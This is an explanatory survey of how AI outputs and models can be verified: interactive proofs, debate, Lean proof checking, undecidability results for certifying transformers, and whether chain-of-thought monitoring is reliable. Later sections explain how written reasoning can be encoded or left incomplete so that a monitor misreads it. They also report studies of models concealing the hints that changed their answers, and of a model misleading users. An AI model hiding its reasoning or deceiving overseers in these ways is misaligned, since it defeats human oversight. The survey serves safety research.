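1. The prover adds up the values for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, leaving *x* open, and sends the formula 4*x* + 6. At 0 and 1 this gives 6 and 10, and the verifier confirms that they add up to 16.
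2. The verifier picks a random value for *x*, say 5, at which the formula gives 26. The prover must now show that *f*(5, 0) + *f*(5, 1) = 26. It sends 10*y* + 8, which gives 8 and 18, and these add up to 26.
3. The verifier picks a random value for *y*, say 7, at which the second formula gives 78. It computes *f*(5, 7) itself, gets 78 and accepts.

A prover that claimed the sum was 17 would have to send a false formula in the first round, such as 5*x* + 6. The true and false formulas are different lines, which cross at most once, so at a random *x* the false one almost certainly gives the wrong value. At *x* = 5 it gives 31 instead of 26. The prover then has to defend another false claim, and this continues each round until the verifier computes *f* itself. With 100 variables the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the proof takes only 100 rounds.

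The claim that no tour is shorter is in PSPACE, so it has an interactive proof, which a verifier can check without going through the routes. The prover still has to do the hard computation, which may be too much for any real machine when the tour is large. Sikka and Sikka also list model checking as too hard to verify. Model checking searches a hardware or software design for states that break a requirement. But *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker that uses interactive proofs to certify its results.

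The verifier needs random numbers that the prover can't predict. The classical theory also assumes that the verifier carries out its part exactly, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. A short program meets this condition, but a person or a language model may not.

### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train a model to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a program that people write by hand and prove sound, meaning that its chance of accepting a wrong answer is below a small limit, called the soundness error. This limit holds for every question and every prover, while the model's success rate is only an average over questions. If the model succeeds on 90% of questions, the user has no verified answer to the other 10%. If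 the soundness error is one in a million, a user who discards rejected answers will almost never receive a wrong one.

As a demonstration, Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6. One way to prove this is to show that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. The equation implies that any number that divides both also divides 6, so no common divisor is larger.

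The approach could in principle extend to every problem in PSPACE, but someone has to define correctness precisely enough to write the verifier. Nobody knows how to do this for a claim such as "this legal advice is sound". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) uses trained verifiers instead of hand-written ones, which makes it possible to attempt such tasks. But a trained verifier doesn't automatically come with a guarantee for every input.

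*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how to recover part of that guarantee. Its method learns from examples of correct reasoning, never accepts a faulty chain, and rejects fewer correct ones as the number of examples grows. But when a problem can have many correct proofs, the method needs a finite list of candidate verifiers, and the number of examples it requires grows in proportion to the list's length. A verifier with 50 on/off settings gives about 10¹⁵ candidates.

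When a language model checks work without any such guarantee, its reliability has to be measured. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs with 91% accuracy and o3's with 89%, while o3 judged its own with 81% accuracy and Gemini's with 92%. This doesn't establish that o3 is too lenient with its own proofs, since the two sets may have differed in difficulty. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but these error rates of 8% to 19% are far above one in a million.

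### Debate

The interactive proofs described above don't work when correctness depends on what a person would say, because human judgement isn't a formula that a verifier can evaluate at a random point, as it does with *f*(5, 7). In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for these cases. Two models argue for opposite answers, each looks for flaws in the other's case, and a person judges the outcome.

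*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a piece of software. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which calls a software library. The judge then only has to check which version of the library is installed. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, an efficient judge can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, and the result still holds when individual steps depend on human judgement.

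Real models have limited computing power, which creates the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes, and a dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. The honest debater can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime. But to identify a range that contains a factor, the honest debater would have to find one, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The dishonest debater can therefore win even though both sides know the argument has a flaw.

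Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoid this problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by having the debaters write out the whole argument. Two debaters that run in polynomial time can then settle any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of questions to a human, however long the argument is. The method requires models that can write their reasoning in a form that a careful person could check from beginning to end, given enough time.

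Prover-estimator debate drops that requirement. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the primes example, the estimator can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will most likely pick a range where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that range into ten again, the error falls to about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

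An honest prover is sure to win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. The claim that most studies support the drug is fairly stable, because overturning it would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong. An argument with a hundred steps that must all be right is much less stable. When the prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects its claim even if it is true. Rejecting a true claim is safer than accepting a false one, but the stability requirement rules out many long deductions.

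The guarantee may also require a very large estimator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a formula for an upper bound on its circuit size. Three of them found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper. Suppose there are ten rounds, eight subclaims per round, a stability parameter of 2 (the conclusion's probability of error is at most twice that of the subclaims) and a 90% chance of a correct answer. Ignoring constant factors, the bound is then about 10²⁰ gates per symbol of input, although the full argument has only about a billion steps. A trained estimator might need far fewer gates.

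Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable models, at least one of them truthful. Whether training produces a truthful one depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. They prove that a single prover is enough if the result is robust, meaning it stays the same when a small share of the human judgements change. If that share is 1%, the verifier needs on the order of a hundred human judgements, however many the whole task involves. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method works for every computation. When the result depends on every judgement, the verifier has to check them all.

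Robustness is a strong assumption, even for the example that opens their paper, a long contract in which every passage must be correct. Suppose the contract has 10,000 passages. If 100 are bad, checking 300 at random finds at least one about 95% of the time. If only one is bad, checking 300 finds it 3% of the time, and a single bad clause can ruin a contract. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This guards against judges' mistakes, but it doesn't make a single bad passage easier to find.

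### Proof checkers and translation

For claims that people can state mathematically, a proof checker makes most of these premises unnecessary. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel can be less capable than the proof's author, and its check doesn't depend on the author being trustworthy. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt OpenAI's Lean proof about matrix multiplication and ran it through two checkers written in different programming languages. Both accepted all 95,910 declarations.

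Lean certifies only the formal statement, so someone still has to read that statement. Maier points out that the formal version of the 9/4 theorem covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the main theorem in the paper also allows division. The formal proof therefore doesn't cover the written theorem in full, though this makes little difference to the exponent, since Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that division can't lower it over infinite fields.

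Lean can accept a model's translation of a written proof even when the written proof is wrong, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked for the argument as a Lean proof, the model used the correct factorization, so the proof Lean accepted was not the one the model had been given.

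Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. One lemma in the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. A later bound on pressure differs from its Lean counterpart in both form and proof. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Readers who have checked the formal statement can therefore rely on Lean to know that the theorem is true, but not to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas. According to *LeanSide* (2026), most research on translating mathematics into formal language has dealt with statements, and less has dealt with whether a formal proof preserves the original reasoning.

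Translating a statement can go wrong too. Suppose a textbook defines *n* as the smallest whole number for which some equation has no solution, but the equation always has a solution. Then *n* doesn't exist. Lean's function for finding the smallest member of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation sets *n* to 0, and the proofs that follow are about 0.

Bastounis and colleagues show that no program, even one that could solve the halting problem, can decide for every definition of this kind whether the number exists. They conclude that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem. But the same limit applies to ordinary software, and there is no reason to think human translators escape it. The result also doesn't show how often translations of ordinary mathematics go wrong. A translator can often avoid the difficulty by writing "if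 *n* exists" into the theorem, which states the hidden assumption without deciding whether it is true.

Models have a mixed record of checking translations. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI models did most of the checking for faithfulness. Lean users then examined the results. Meta had reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error.

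GPT-6 Astra did better on the Navier–Stokes proof. When Bastounis and colleagues asked it about the two mismatched passages, it described each discrepancy in just over three minutes. But they had told it where to look and what they suspected, so this doesn't show it would have found the problems in an open-ended review.

The same weakness affects proofs about software. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement "the output is in ascending order", and Lean would accept a proof that it does. A proper specification for sorting must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A missing requirement is much harder to notice in a specification for a large program or for the weights of a neural network.

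## Whether a transformer's behaviour can be formally certified

A proof checker can confirm that one answer is right, but a developer may also want a proof about every prompt, for example that none can make a model reveal a password. Testing can't provide this, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that any method that only observes a model's outputs must, in the worst case, try every input. A certificate for the whole model therefore has to use its weights or the structure of its inputs.

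Theorists usually study the simpler question of whether a given transformer accepts at least one input, which is called satisfiability. Certification reduces to this question. For example, one can prove that a filter never allows a forbidden prompt by combining the filter with a test for forbidden prompts and showing that the combination accepts no input.

Simple machines are easy to certify. The machine that tracks five cups has 120 states and ten possible swaps from each, so a program can find every reachable arrangement by checking 1,200 transitions, even though there are infinitely many sequences of swaps. Certification gets harder as machines become more expressive, because predicting what a machine will do can require working out the result of any computation it can perform.

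### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that if some ordinary programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem applies to properties such as "never outputs the password", but not to "has fewer than 100 layers", which describes how a program is written rather than what it does.

Suppose a certifier could always tell whether a program ever outputs the password. For any program *P*, we could write a new program that runs *P* and outputs the password if *P* stops. The new program is safe exactly when *P* runs forever, so the certifier would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Transformers with unlimited reasoning steps are Turing-complete, so the same argument applies to them.

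Restricting a transformer to one pass doesn't make it certifiable in general if its prompt can have any length. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that satisfiability, or whether a transformer accepts any input at all, is undecidable even for softmax transformers with two attention layers and no information about word order. The proof uses polynomial equations such as *x*² − 2*y*² = 7. A transformer can count the *a*s and *b*s in its input and accept if the counts solve the equation, as they do for *aaab* (9 − 2 = 7). This transformer accepts some input exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers, and Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation. Certifying the transformer is harder than running it because the certifier must determine whether a solution exists among infinitely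 many candidates, while each run checks only one.

### What a length limit changes

Real models have a fixed context window, such as the 256,000 tokens Kolaitis and Sengupta give as an example. Any such limit makes the question decidable, because a program could try every prompt, but a 256,000-token window allows about 10 to the power 1.3 million prompts.

The table shows how hard satisfiability is for several kinds of transformer. NEXPTIME resembles NP, except that the solution can be exponentially long. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with exponential memory. "Complete" problems are the hardest in their class.

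| Transformer | Input length | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Average hard attention, exact numbers or log precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Softmax, two attention layers, no position information | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Average hard attention | At most *n*, with cost measured against *n* | NP-complete |
| Average hard attention | At most *n*, with cost measured against the number of digits in *n* | NEXPTIME-complete |
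| Fixed precision, position codes that repeat | Unlimited | In NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, any position codes | Unlimited | Decidable, at least as hard as all of NEXPTIME |
| Unique hard attention with a mask | Unlimited | EXPSPACE-complete |

The second row comes from *The Counting Power of Transformers*, the last from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), and the others from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024). The average-hard-attention models in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* also have rich positional encodings and use a small neural network in computing the attention score.

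The results in the last two rows don't depend on a conjecture, unlike the claim that a single pass can't track five cups. NEXPTIME and EXPSPACE are both known to contain problems outside P, so no polynomial-time method can settle the question for every transformer in those rows. The same conclusion holds for the NP-complete row only if P and NP are different, which is unproven.

### From a tiling puzzle to a transformer

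Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the EXPSPACE result by turning a puzzle into a transformer:

1. The puzzle supplies several types of square tile with a number on each edge. It asks whether copies of them can fill a grid 2ᴺ columns wide, with any number of rows, so that touching edges match. There are also rules for the border and the final tile. Such a puzzle can describe the run of a computer with about 2ᴺ memory cells. Each row shows the memory at one moment, and the matching edges force the next row to show the next moment.
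2. A string can describe a filled grid by listing the tiles row by row, each with its column number in binary. With four columns, the numbers run 00, 01, 10, 11 and then start again at 00.
3. The transformer checks this string. One attention operation looks back at the previous tile, to check that the column number has gone up by one and that the side edges match. Another finds the most recent tile with the same column number, which is the tile directly below, and checks those edges.
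4. The transformer accepts a string only if it describes a correct grid. Anyone who can decide whether it accepts any string can therefore solve the puzzle.

The columns in a row of about a million tiles can be numbered with only 20 bits each, so a small transformer can check an enormous grid. The shortest string it accepts can also be enormous. Bergsträßer and colleagues construct transformers whose size grows like a fixed power of *n* but whose shortest accepted string has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10³⁰⁸ for *n* = 10.

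A model with a context window of 256,000 tokens may be safe even if an unlimited version of it would misbehave on a prompt of 10³⁰⁸ tokens, which nobody could ever type. For deployed models, the NP-complete row is therefore more relevant than the EXPSPACE one, and software often solves NP-complete problems that arise in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggest looking for kinds of transformer that can't encode such large counters. They already show that one restriction on masking and on how attention breaks ties lowers the problem's complexity to NEXPTIME.

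All these results concern methods that always finish and are always right. They don't apply to a certifier that may return "don't know", as Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange acknowledge.

### "Alignment is undecidable"

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to AI and conclude that no program can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given standard. It may still be possible to certify a particular model, because Rice's theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for all programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops is safe. A developer only has to certify the model they plan to release, and can choose a design that makes the proof easier.

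Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some safe programs have no safety proof in a given formal system. A developer who insists on proof would have to reject or redesign those programs, which may be expensive, but proofs for other programs would still be valid.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen give a more recent version of the argument in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. They describe an agent that pursues its assigned goal while simulating another program one instruction at a time, and switches to a different goal if that program ever stops. Certifying that the agent will keep its goal forever would require knowing that the program never stops, which no algorithm can determine for every program. So no algorithm can always give a correct answer about whether an agent of this kind will keep its goal forever.

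The press headline *No algorithm can certify AI agents keep their goals, SUSTech paper argues* (Rijo, 2026) is broader than the theorem because it omits "every" and "for all time". Both qualifiers matter, because Li and colleagues point out that simulation can check any fixed number of steps, and that their theorem doesn't cover narrower classes of system or methods that may abstain.

The second result is about what a monitor can observe, not about computability. Suppose a coding agent has to update one service and reaches it through an alias. If the alias secretly points to a different service that returns the same responses, the agent's log is identical whether it updated the right service or the wrong one. No monitor that reads only the log can judge both cases correctly. This result is correct and useful, and the remedy is to give the monitor an authenticated record of which service the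 alias points to.

Li and colleagues conclude that human judgement is an "ineliminable structural requirement", but neither result establishes this. The missing record can come from a database, and there is no evidence that people can solve the halting problem either. They concede that it would take "a separate argument" to show that a human could supply such answers. Their case for human judgement rests on a further premise, that only people or institutions have the authority to set an AI system's goals, which is reasonable but doesn't follow from any theorem about computation.

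Because nobody can certify in advance everything that every agent will do, the paper recommends checking agents as they run. It uses the compounding formula to space the checks so that each stretch between them has at least an even chance of being error-free. At 95% accuracy per step, that allows 13 steps between checks.

The formula doesn't show that frequent checks beat a single check at the end. For a 100-step task with checks that fix 99% of errors, it gives a risk of at most 3.8% that some checkpoint leaves an error, and 1% for a single final check. The two figures aren't comparable because the first includes errors that a later check repairs. The better reason to check early is that some actions can't be undone.

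### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues argue that developers can avoid undecidability by building systems that always halt. A network with a fixed number of layers always halts, so a program can test it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs of *L* bits. An agent loop that runs the network repeatedly might never end, but a cap on the total number of steps guarantees that it halts.

This makes the question decidable, but not practical to answer. Ten tokens take about 170 bits, so there are about 2¹⁷⁰ possible inputs. Melo and colleagues suggest designing for about 2⁸⁰ steps, and even that would take 38 million years at a billion steps a second. Halting also doesn't make a system safe, as they point out, but only means that a program could find the answer.

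Another proposal is to build models from verified parts, combining them only in ways that preserve the verified property. This works for halting, since a stack of layers halts if each layer does. It is harder for a property such as harmlessness, because two pieces of advice that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

Their most practical proposal is a filter, in which a judge program inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a fixed, approved one. The system then provably never releases an output that the judge rejects, however large or opaque the model is. The proof is trivial, and all the difficulty lies in writing the judge.

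In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that this solution does not cover systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, though it may be intractable. But he proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a property that holds now will still hold after the next change. He concludes that only "narrow" systems, which have stopped changing their behaviour, can stay certified.

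This argument again applies a result about systems in general to each individual system. A developer could build a system that installs an update only if it comes with a proof, accepted by a fixed checker, that the property still holds. Every later version would then have the property, although the system would reject some safe updates for lack of a proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this approach, known as proof-carrying code, and treats it as a sacrifice of generality or speed. That sacrifice may well be large, but whether the system still counts as "general" is partly a matter of definition, and the theorem doesn't measure how much capability it would lose.

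### What researchers have certified

Most practical certificates concern robustness, meaning that small changes to an input can't change the network's decision. A common method tracks the range of values each neuron can take, treating each neuron separately. Suppose a network has one input *x* between 0 and 1, two neurons that both copy *x*, and an output equal to the first neuron minus the second plus 0.5. The output is always 0.5. But the method allows for one neuron being 0 while the other is 1, so it puts the output between −0.5 and 1.5 and can't certify that it is positive.

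Splitting the input range into five equal pieces solves the problem, because the neurons then differ by at most 0.2 within each piece, so the output is at least 0.3. With a thousand inputs, however, splitting each range into five gives 5¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Modern verifiers split ranges much more efficiently, but tighter bounds still require longer searches.

These methods work well on small networks. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. In the field's annual competition in 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

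Transformers have proved much harder to certify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes work on them as sparse. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops certificates for models the size of BERT-tiny, which has two layers and about 4 million parameters, and GPT-2, whose smallest version has about 124 million parameters. The largest models with public weights have about a trillion, over 200,000 times as many as BERT-tiny. One of the paper's experiments tested attention heads in BERT-tiny's first layer on sets of five paraphrased sentences. A standard certificate, covering every input vector within 0.002 of the original, did not distinguish two of the heads, but a certificate shaped to fit the paraphrases did.

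*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts techniques for spreading large models across many processors. That should help with memory, but more hardware alone doesn't tighten bounds that loosen with every layer.

Developers could also train models to be easier to certify, for instance by limiting how much the output can change when the input changes slightly. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this would reduce their capability too much. If each layer may at most double a difference, the guarantee for 100 layers still allows it to grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. Tighter limits stop attention from focusing sharply on one position, as many algorithms require.

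### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Another approach is to work out how a model solves its task and base the proof on that. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models attend more to larger numbers (about 3.4 times more for each increase of 1) and copy the number they attend to.

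There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 17 million, so brute force is possible. A shorter proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 12, 50, 31, 7, it checks versions in which 12 or 31 fills the remaining places. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12s and 31s can't do more harm than the worse of the two alone. Still shorter proofs rely on more of the mechanism. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

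| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check simplified inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Best of the shorter proofs that use more of the mechanism | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. But it guarantees average accuracy, which is weaker than showing that the model never fails. An attacker needs only one input that the model gets wrong, and a bound of 95.3% allows nearly 800,000 of them.

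Gross and colleagues also found an obstacle to scaling up such proofs. When they approximated several of a model's matrices separately, the proof had to allow for the small errors adding up in the worst possible way, which made the guarantee useless. The actual error was orders of magnitude smaller than this worst case. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, a large model might behave reliably without there being a short proof that it does.

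Researchers have made progress on verifying objects simpler than transformers, despite undecidability. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, check programs in C-RASP, the counting language that describes many tasks transformers learn well. No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts at least one string, but by translating the programs into a language that existing verification software supports, they synthesised and verified each of their benchmarks within 300 seconds. Their method can prove, for example, that two programs agree on strings of every length. Extending a guarantee about a program to a trained transformer would require a proof that the two behave identically.

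Even a proof about the right weights may not hold for the deployed model if the proof assumes exact arithmetic. A certificate has to account for rounding on the hardware that runs the model.

### Stating what is forbidden

Every certificate needs a formal statement of what the model must not do. For ACAS Xu, engineers can write conditions on distances, speeds and recommended turns. Nobody has a formula for "never helps someone build a weapon", because whether a paragraph helps depends on what it means and what the reader already knows. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* estimates that verification of language-model agents is three to four years behind verification of neural networks generally. It expects the gap between formal statements and meaning to be harder to close for agents because they produce natural language. It finds no system for verifying agents' plans that is sound, complete and scalable,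 captures meaning, and keeps the agent useful.

A developer could define dangerous text as whatever a second neural network labels dangerous, and try to prove that the model never produces it. Any mistakes in those labels would carry over to the proof. A filter that blocks all text the second network labels dangerous gives the same guarantee without any analysis of the first model.

Better AI will make proofs easier to find when they exist. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that language models are well suited to proposing proofs for a proof checker to test. But better AI doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists for a given set of weights, or that the formal statement is the right one.

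For now, ordinary software around a model is far easier to certify than the model itself. An engineer can specify precisely that no payment above $100 leaves an account without a signature, and can prove that a small payment program enforces this rule by checking every request. The proof holds whatever requests the model sends, provided the model has no other way to move money.

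## Whether the written reasoning must be faithful

Because nobody can yet certify a large model's behaviour in advance, developers also monitor what it writes. An automated monitor reads the chain of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour for a person or another program to review or block the response. How much it can catch depends on what the chain reveals. A chain of thought is faithful if it reports the factors and steps that actually produced the answer. Some people think the theorems about serial computation guarantee faithfulness, because they show that a transformer has to write something down to solve certain problems.

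### The argument from necessity

The best-known version of the argument comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

1. A single forward pass can do only a limited number of computations in series.
2. Some tasks need more than that, including the most dangerous ones.
3. The extra computation has to pass through the written tokens.
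4. People can read those tokens.
5. So on these tasks, an overseer can see the model's reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues accept the four premises with qualifications, but they deny that the conclusion is guaranteed. Even on a hard task, they write, the chain might contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the incriminating part stays hidden. The theorems support less of the argument than its form suggests:

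| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| 1. One pass is limited | A theorem, for a fixed number of layers |
| 2a. Some tasks need more | A theorem, for long enough inputs and usually assuming that TC0 differs from NC1 or P |
| 2b. Dangerous tasks are among them | Added premise |
| 3. The rest passes through tokens | The design of standard transformers |
| 4. People can read the tokens | Added premise |
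| 5. The overseer sees the reasoning | Needs a further premise, that the tokens include what the overseer is looking for |

For the second premise, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives the example of planning when actions have partly random effects. Under widely held conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve every problem of this kind. But that result is about the hardest planning problems as their size grows without limit, while a plan to sabotage a test might have three steps. Korbak and colleagues say it is an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. Some harms clearly don't. For example, marking down a job applicant because of their sex probably takes very little serial computation, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

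The third premise follows from the transformer's design, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones until the model writes a token. The premise does not hold for designs that feed vectors back instead of tokens.

No theorem about circuits supports the fourth premise, because the definition of a circuit doesn't involve English. In the formal version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the user has to specify which points in the computation count as interpretable, so the analysis assumes readability. They suggest two ways to justify the assumption: testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, and considering what training optimised the text for. Training on human writing gives a model a strong tendency to use words in their ordinary meanings, but reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does nothing to maintain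 that tendency.

People often skip these added premises. sevdeawesome (2024), in *Whirlwind Tour of Chain of Thought Literature Relevant to Automating Alignment Research*, considers a future in which models need written reasoning to produce new knowledge, and infers that we "can explain why they arrived at a decision." *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes hard tasks as "forcing models to reveal their reasoning". *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to make models interpretable, as did 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

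### The cups in code

The cup problem shows how little the theorems require of the tokens. In the construction described earlier, the model writes down the arrangement after each swap. Now change its weights so that it writes C for cup A, D for B, E for C, A for D and B for E:

| Swap | True arrangement | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BACDE | DCEAB |
| 2 | BCADE | DECAB |
| 3 | BCEDA | DEBAC |
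| 4 | DCEBA | AEBDC |

To find cup A, the model looks for the letter C, which is at place 5, and answers correctly. An overseer who reads the text literally would think cup A had ended at place 1. The network is no bigger than before, since only the entries in its lookup table have changed. The code doesn't have to use the cups' letters either. With one token for each of the 120 arrangements, any 120 different words could encode the state exactly, even if the trace then read like a shopping list. There are about 7 × 10¹⁹⁸ ways to assign those words to the arrangements.

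The text can also be accurate but incomplete. A model that applies two swaps per pass would write only BCADE and DCEBA. Its table would need 12,000 entries instead of 1,200, which is still a fixed number.

The written reasoning also doesn't have to include the model's motives. Suppose a model tracks the cups correctly and then gives a false answer because it learned in training to mislead a certain kind of user. It can switch from the true answer to the false one in the last pass. An overseer who reads DCEBA can tell that the answer is wrong, but can't tell why from the trace.

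In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue that all written reasoning should be understood this way. They compare a language model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets they can read the board and add one word. It would be sensible to write down intermediate results, perhaps in abbreviations that nobody else understands. The notes are there to help with the next step, so a visitor who read them as an account of the person's thinking could easily misunderstand them.

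Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number can be computed from the earlier ones, so a program that writes them down stores what it needs to compute the next. But the list doesn't show how the program computes them. To get 42, it might add up products of earlier terms (14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14), or it might multiply 14 by 3 using a different formula. Both methods leave the same trace. A program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. Its trace would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, but the final answer would still be 42.

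This establishes that written reasoning need not be an explanation. Levy and colleagues go further and say outright that it isn't a faithful one, although the experiments they cite show only that it is sometimes unfaithful. They also raise the possibility that training on human language pushes models to store their state in words with roughly their ordinary meanings. A model would have to learn a private code in addition to the ordinary meanings it already learns in training. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models use words in the ordinary way.

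### Hints that change the answer

Most experiments on faithfulness insert something into the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. The best-known early example is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to the post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the paper used sets of similar questions that differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the final answers, but none of the written reasoning mentioned it.

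In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic asked models trained to reason at length multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint could be a statement such as "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)", an answer key in the question's metadata, or leaked grading code. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint and relied on it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint 39% of the time. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) uses this result as an example of false precision, arguing that such figures depend on the method used to classify the reasoning and so aren't objective properties of the model.

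A 2026 replication from Redwood Research, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, supports this. It found that DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints much less often than the Anthropic paper had reported, and acknowledged them much more often. When Claude 3 Opus, an older model, replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of the same transcripts, the measured acknowledgement rate fell close to the published figure. Without correct labels, we can't tell which judge is right.

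All thirty models in the replication still followed some wrong hints. Every model was also more likely to acknowledge a hint when it was wrong than when it was correct, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because a model that receives a correct hint may also work out the answer properly. Two checks for such problems cut the median gap to about 20 points but didn't remove it for any model. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely acknowledged them, but outsiders can see only summaries of their reasoning, which may have left out mentions of the hints.

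Being able to read the reasoning makes a great difference to an overseer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. The model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer in 55.4% of them, and in neither in 11.8%. An overseer who read only the answers would miss about two thirds of the cases, while one who read the reasoning would miss about an eighth.

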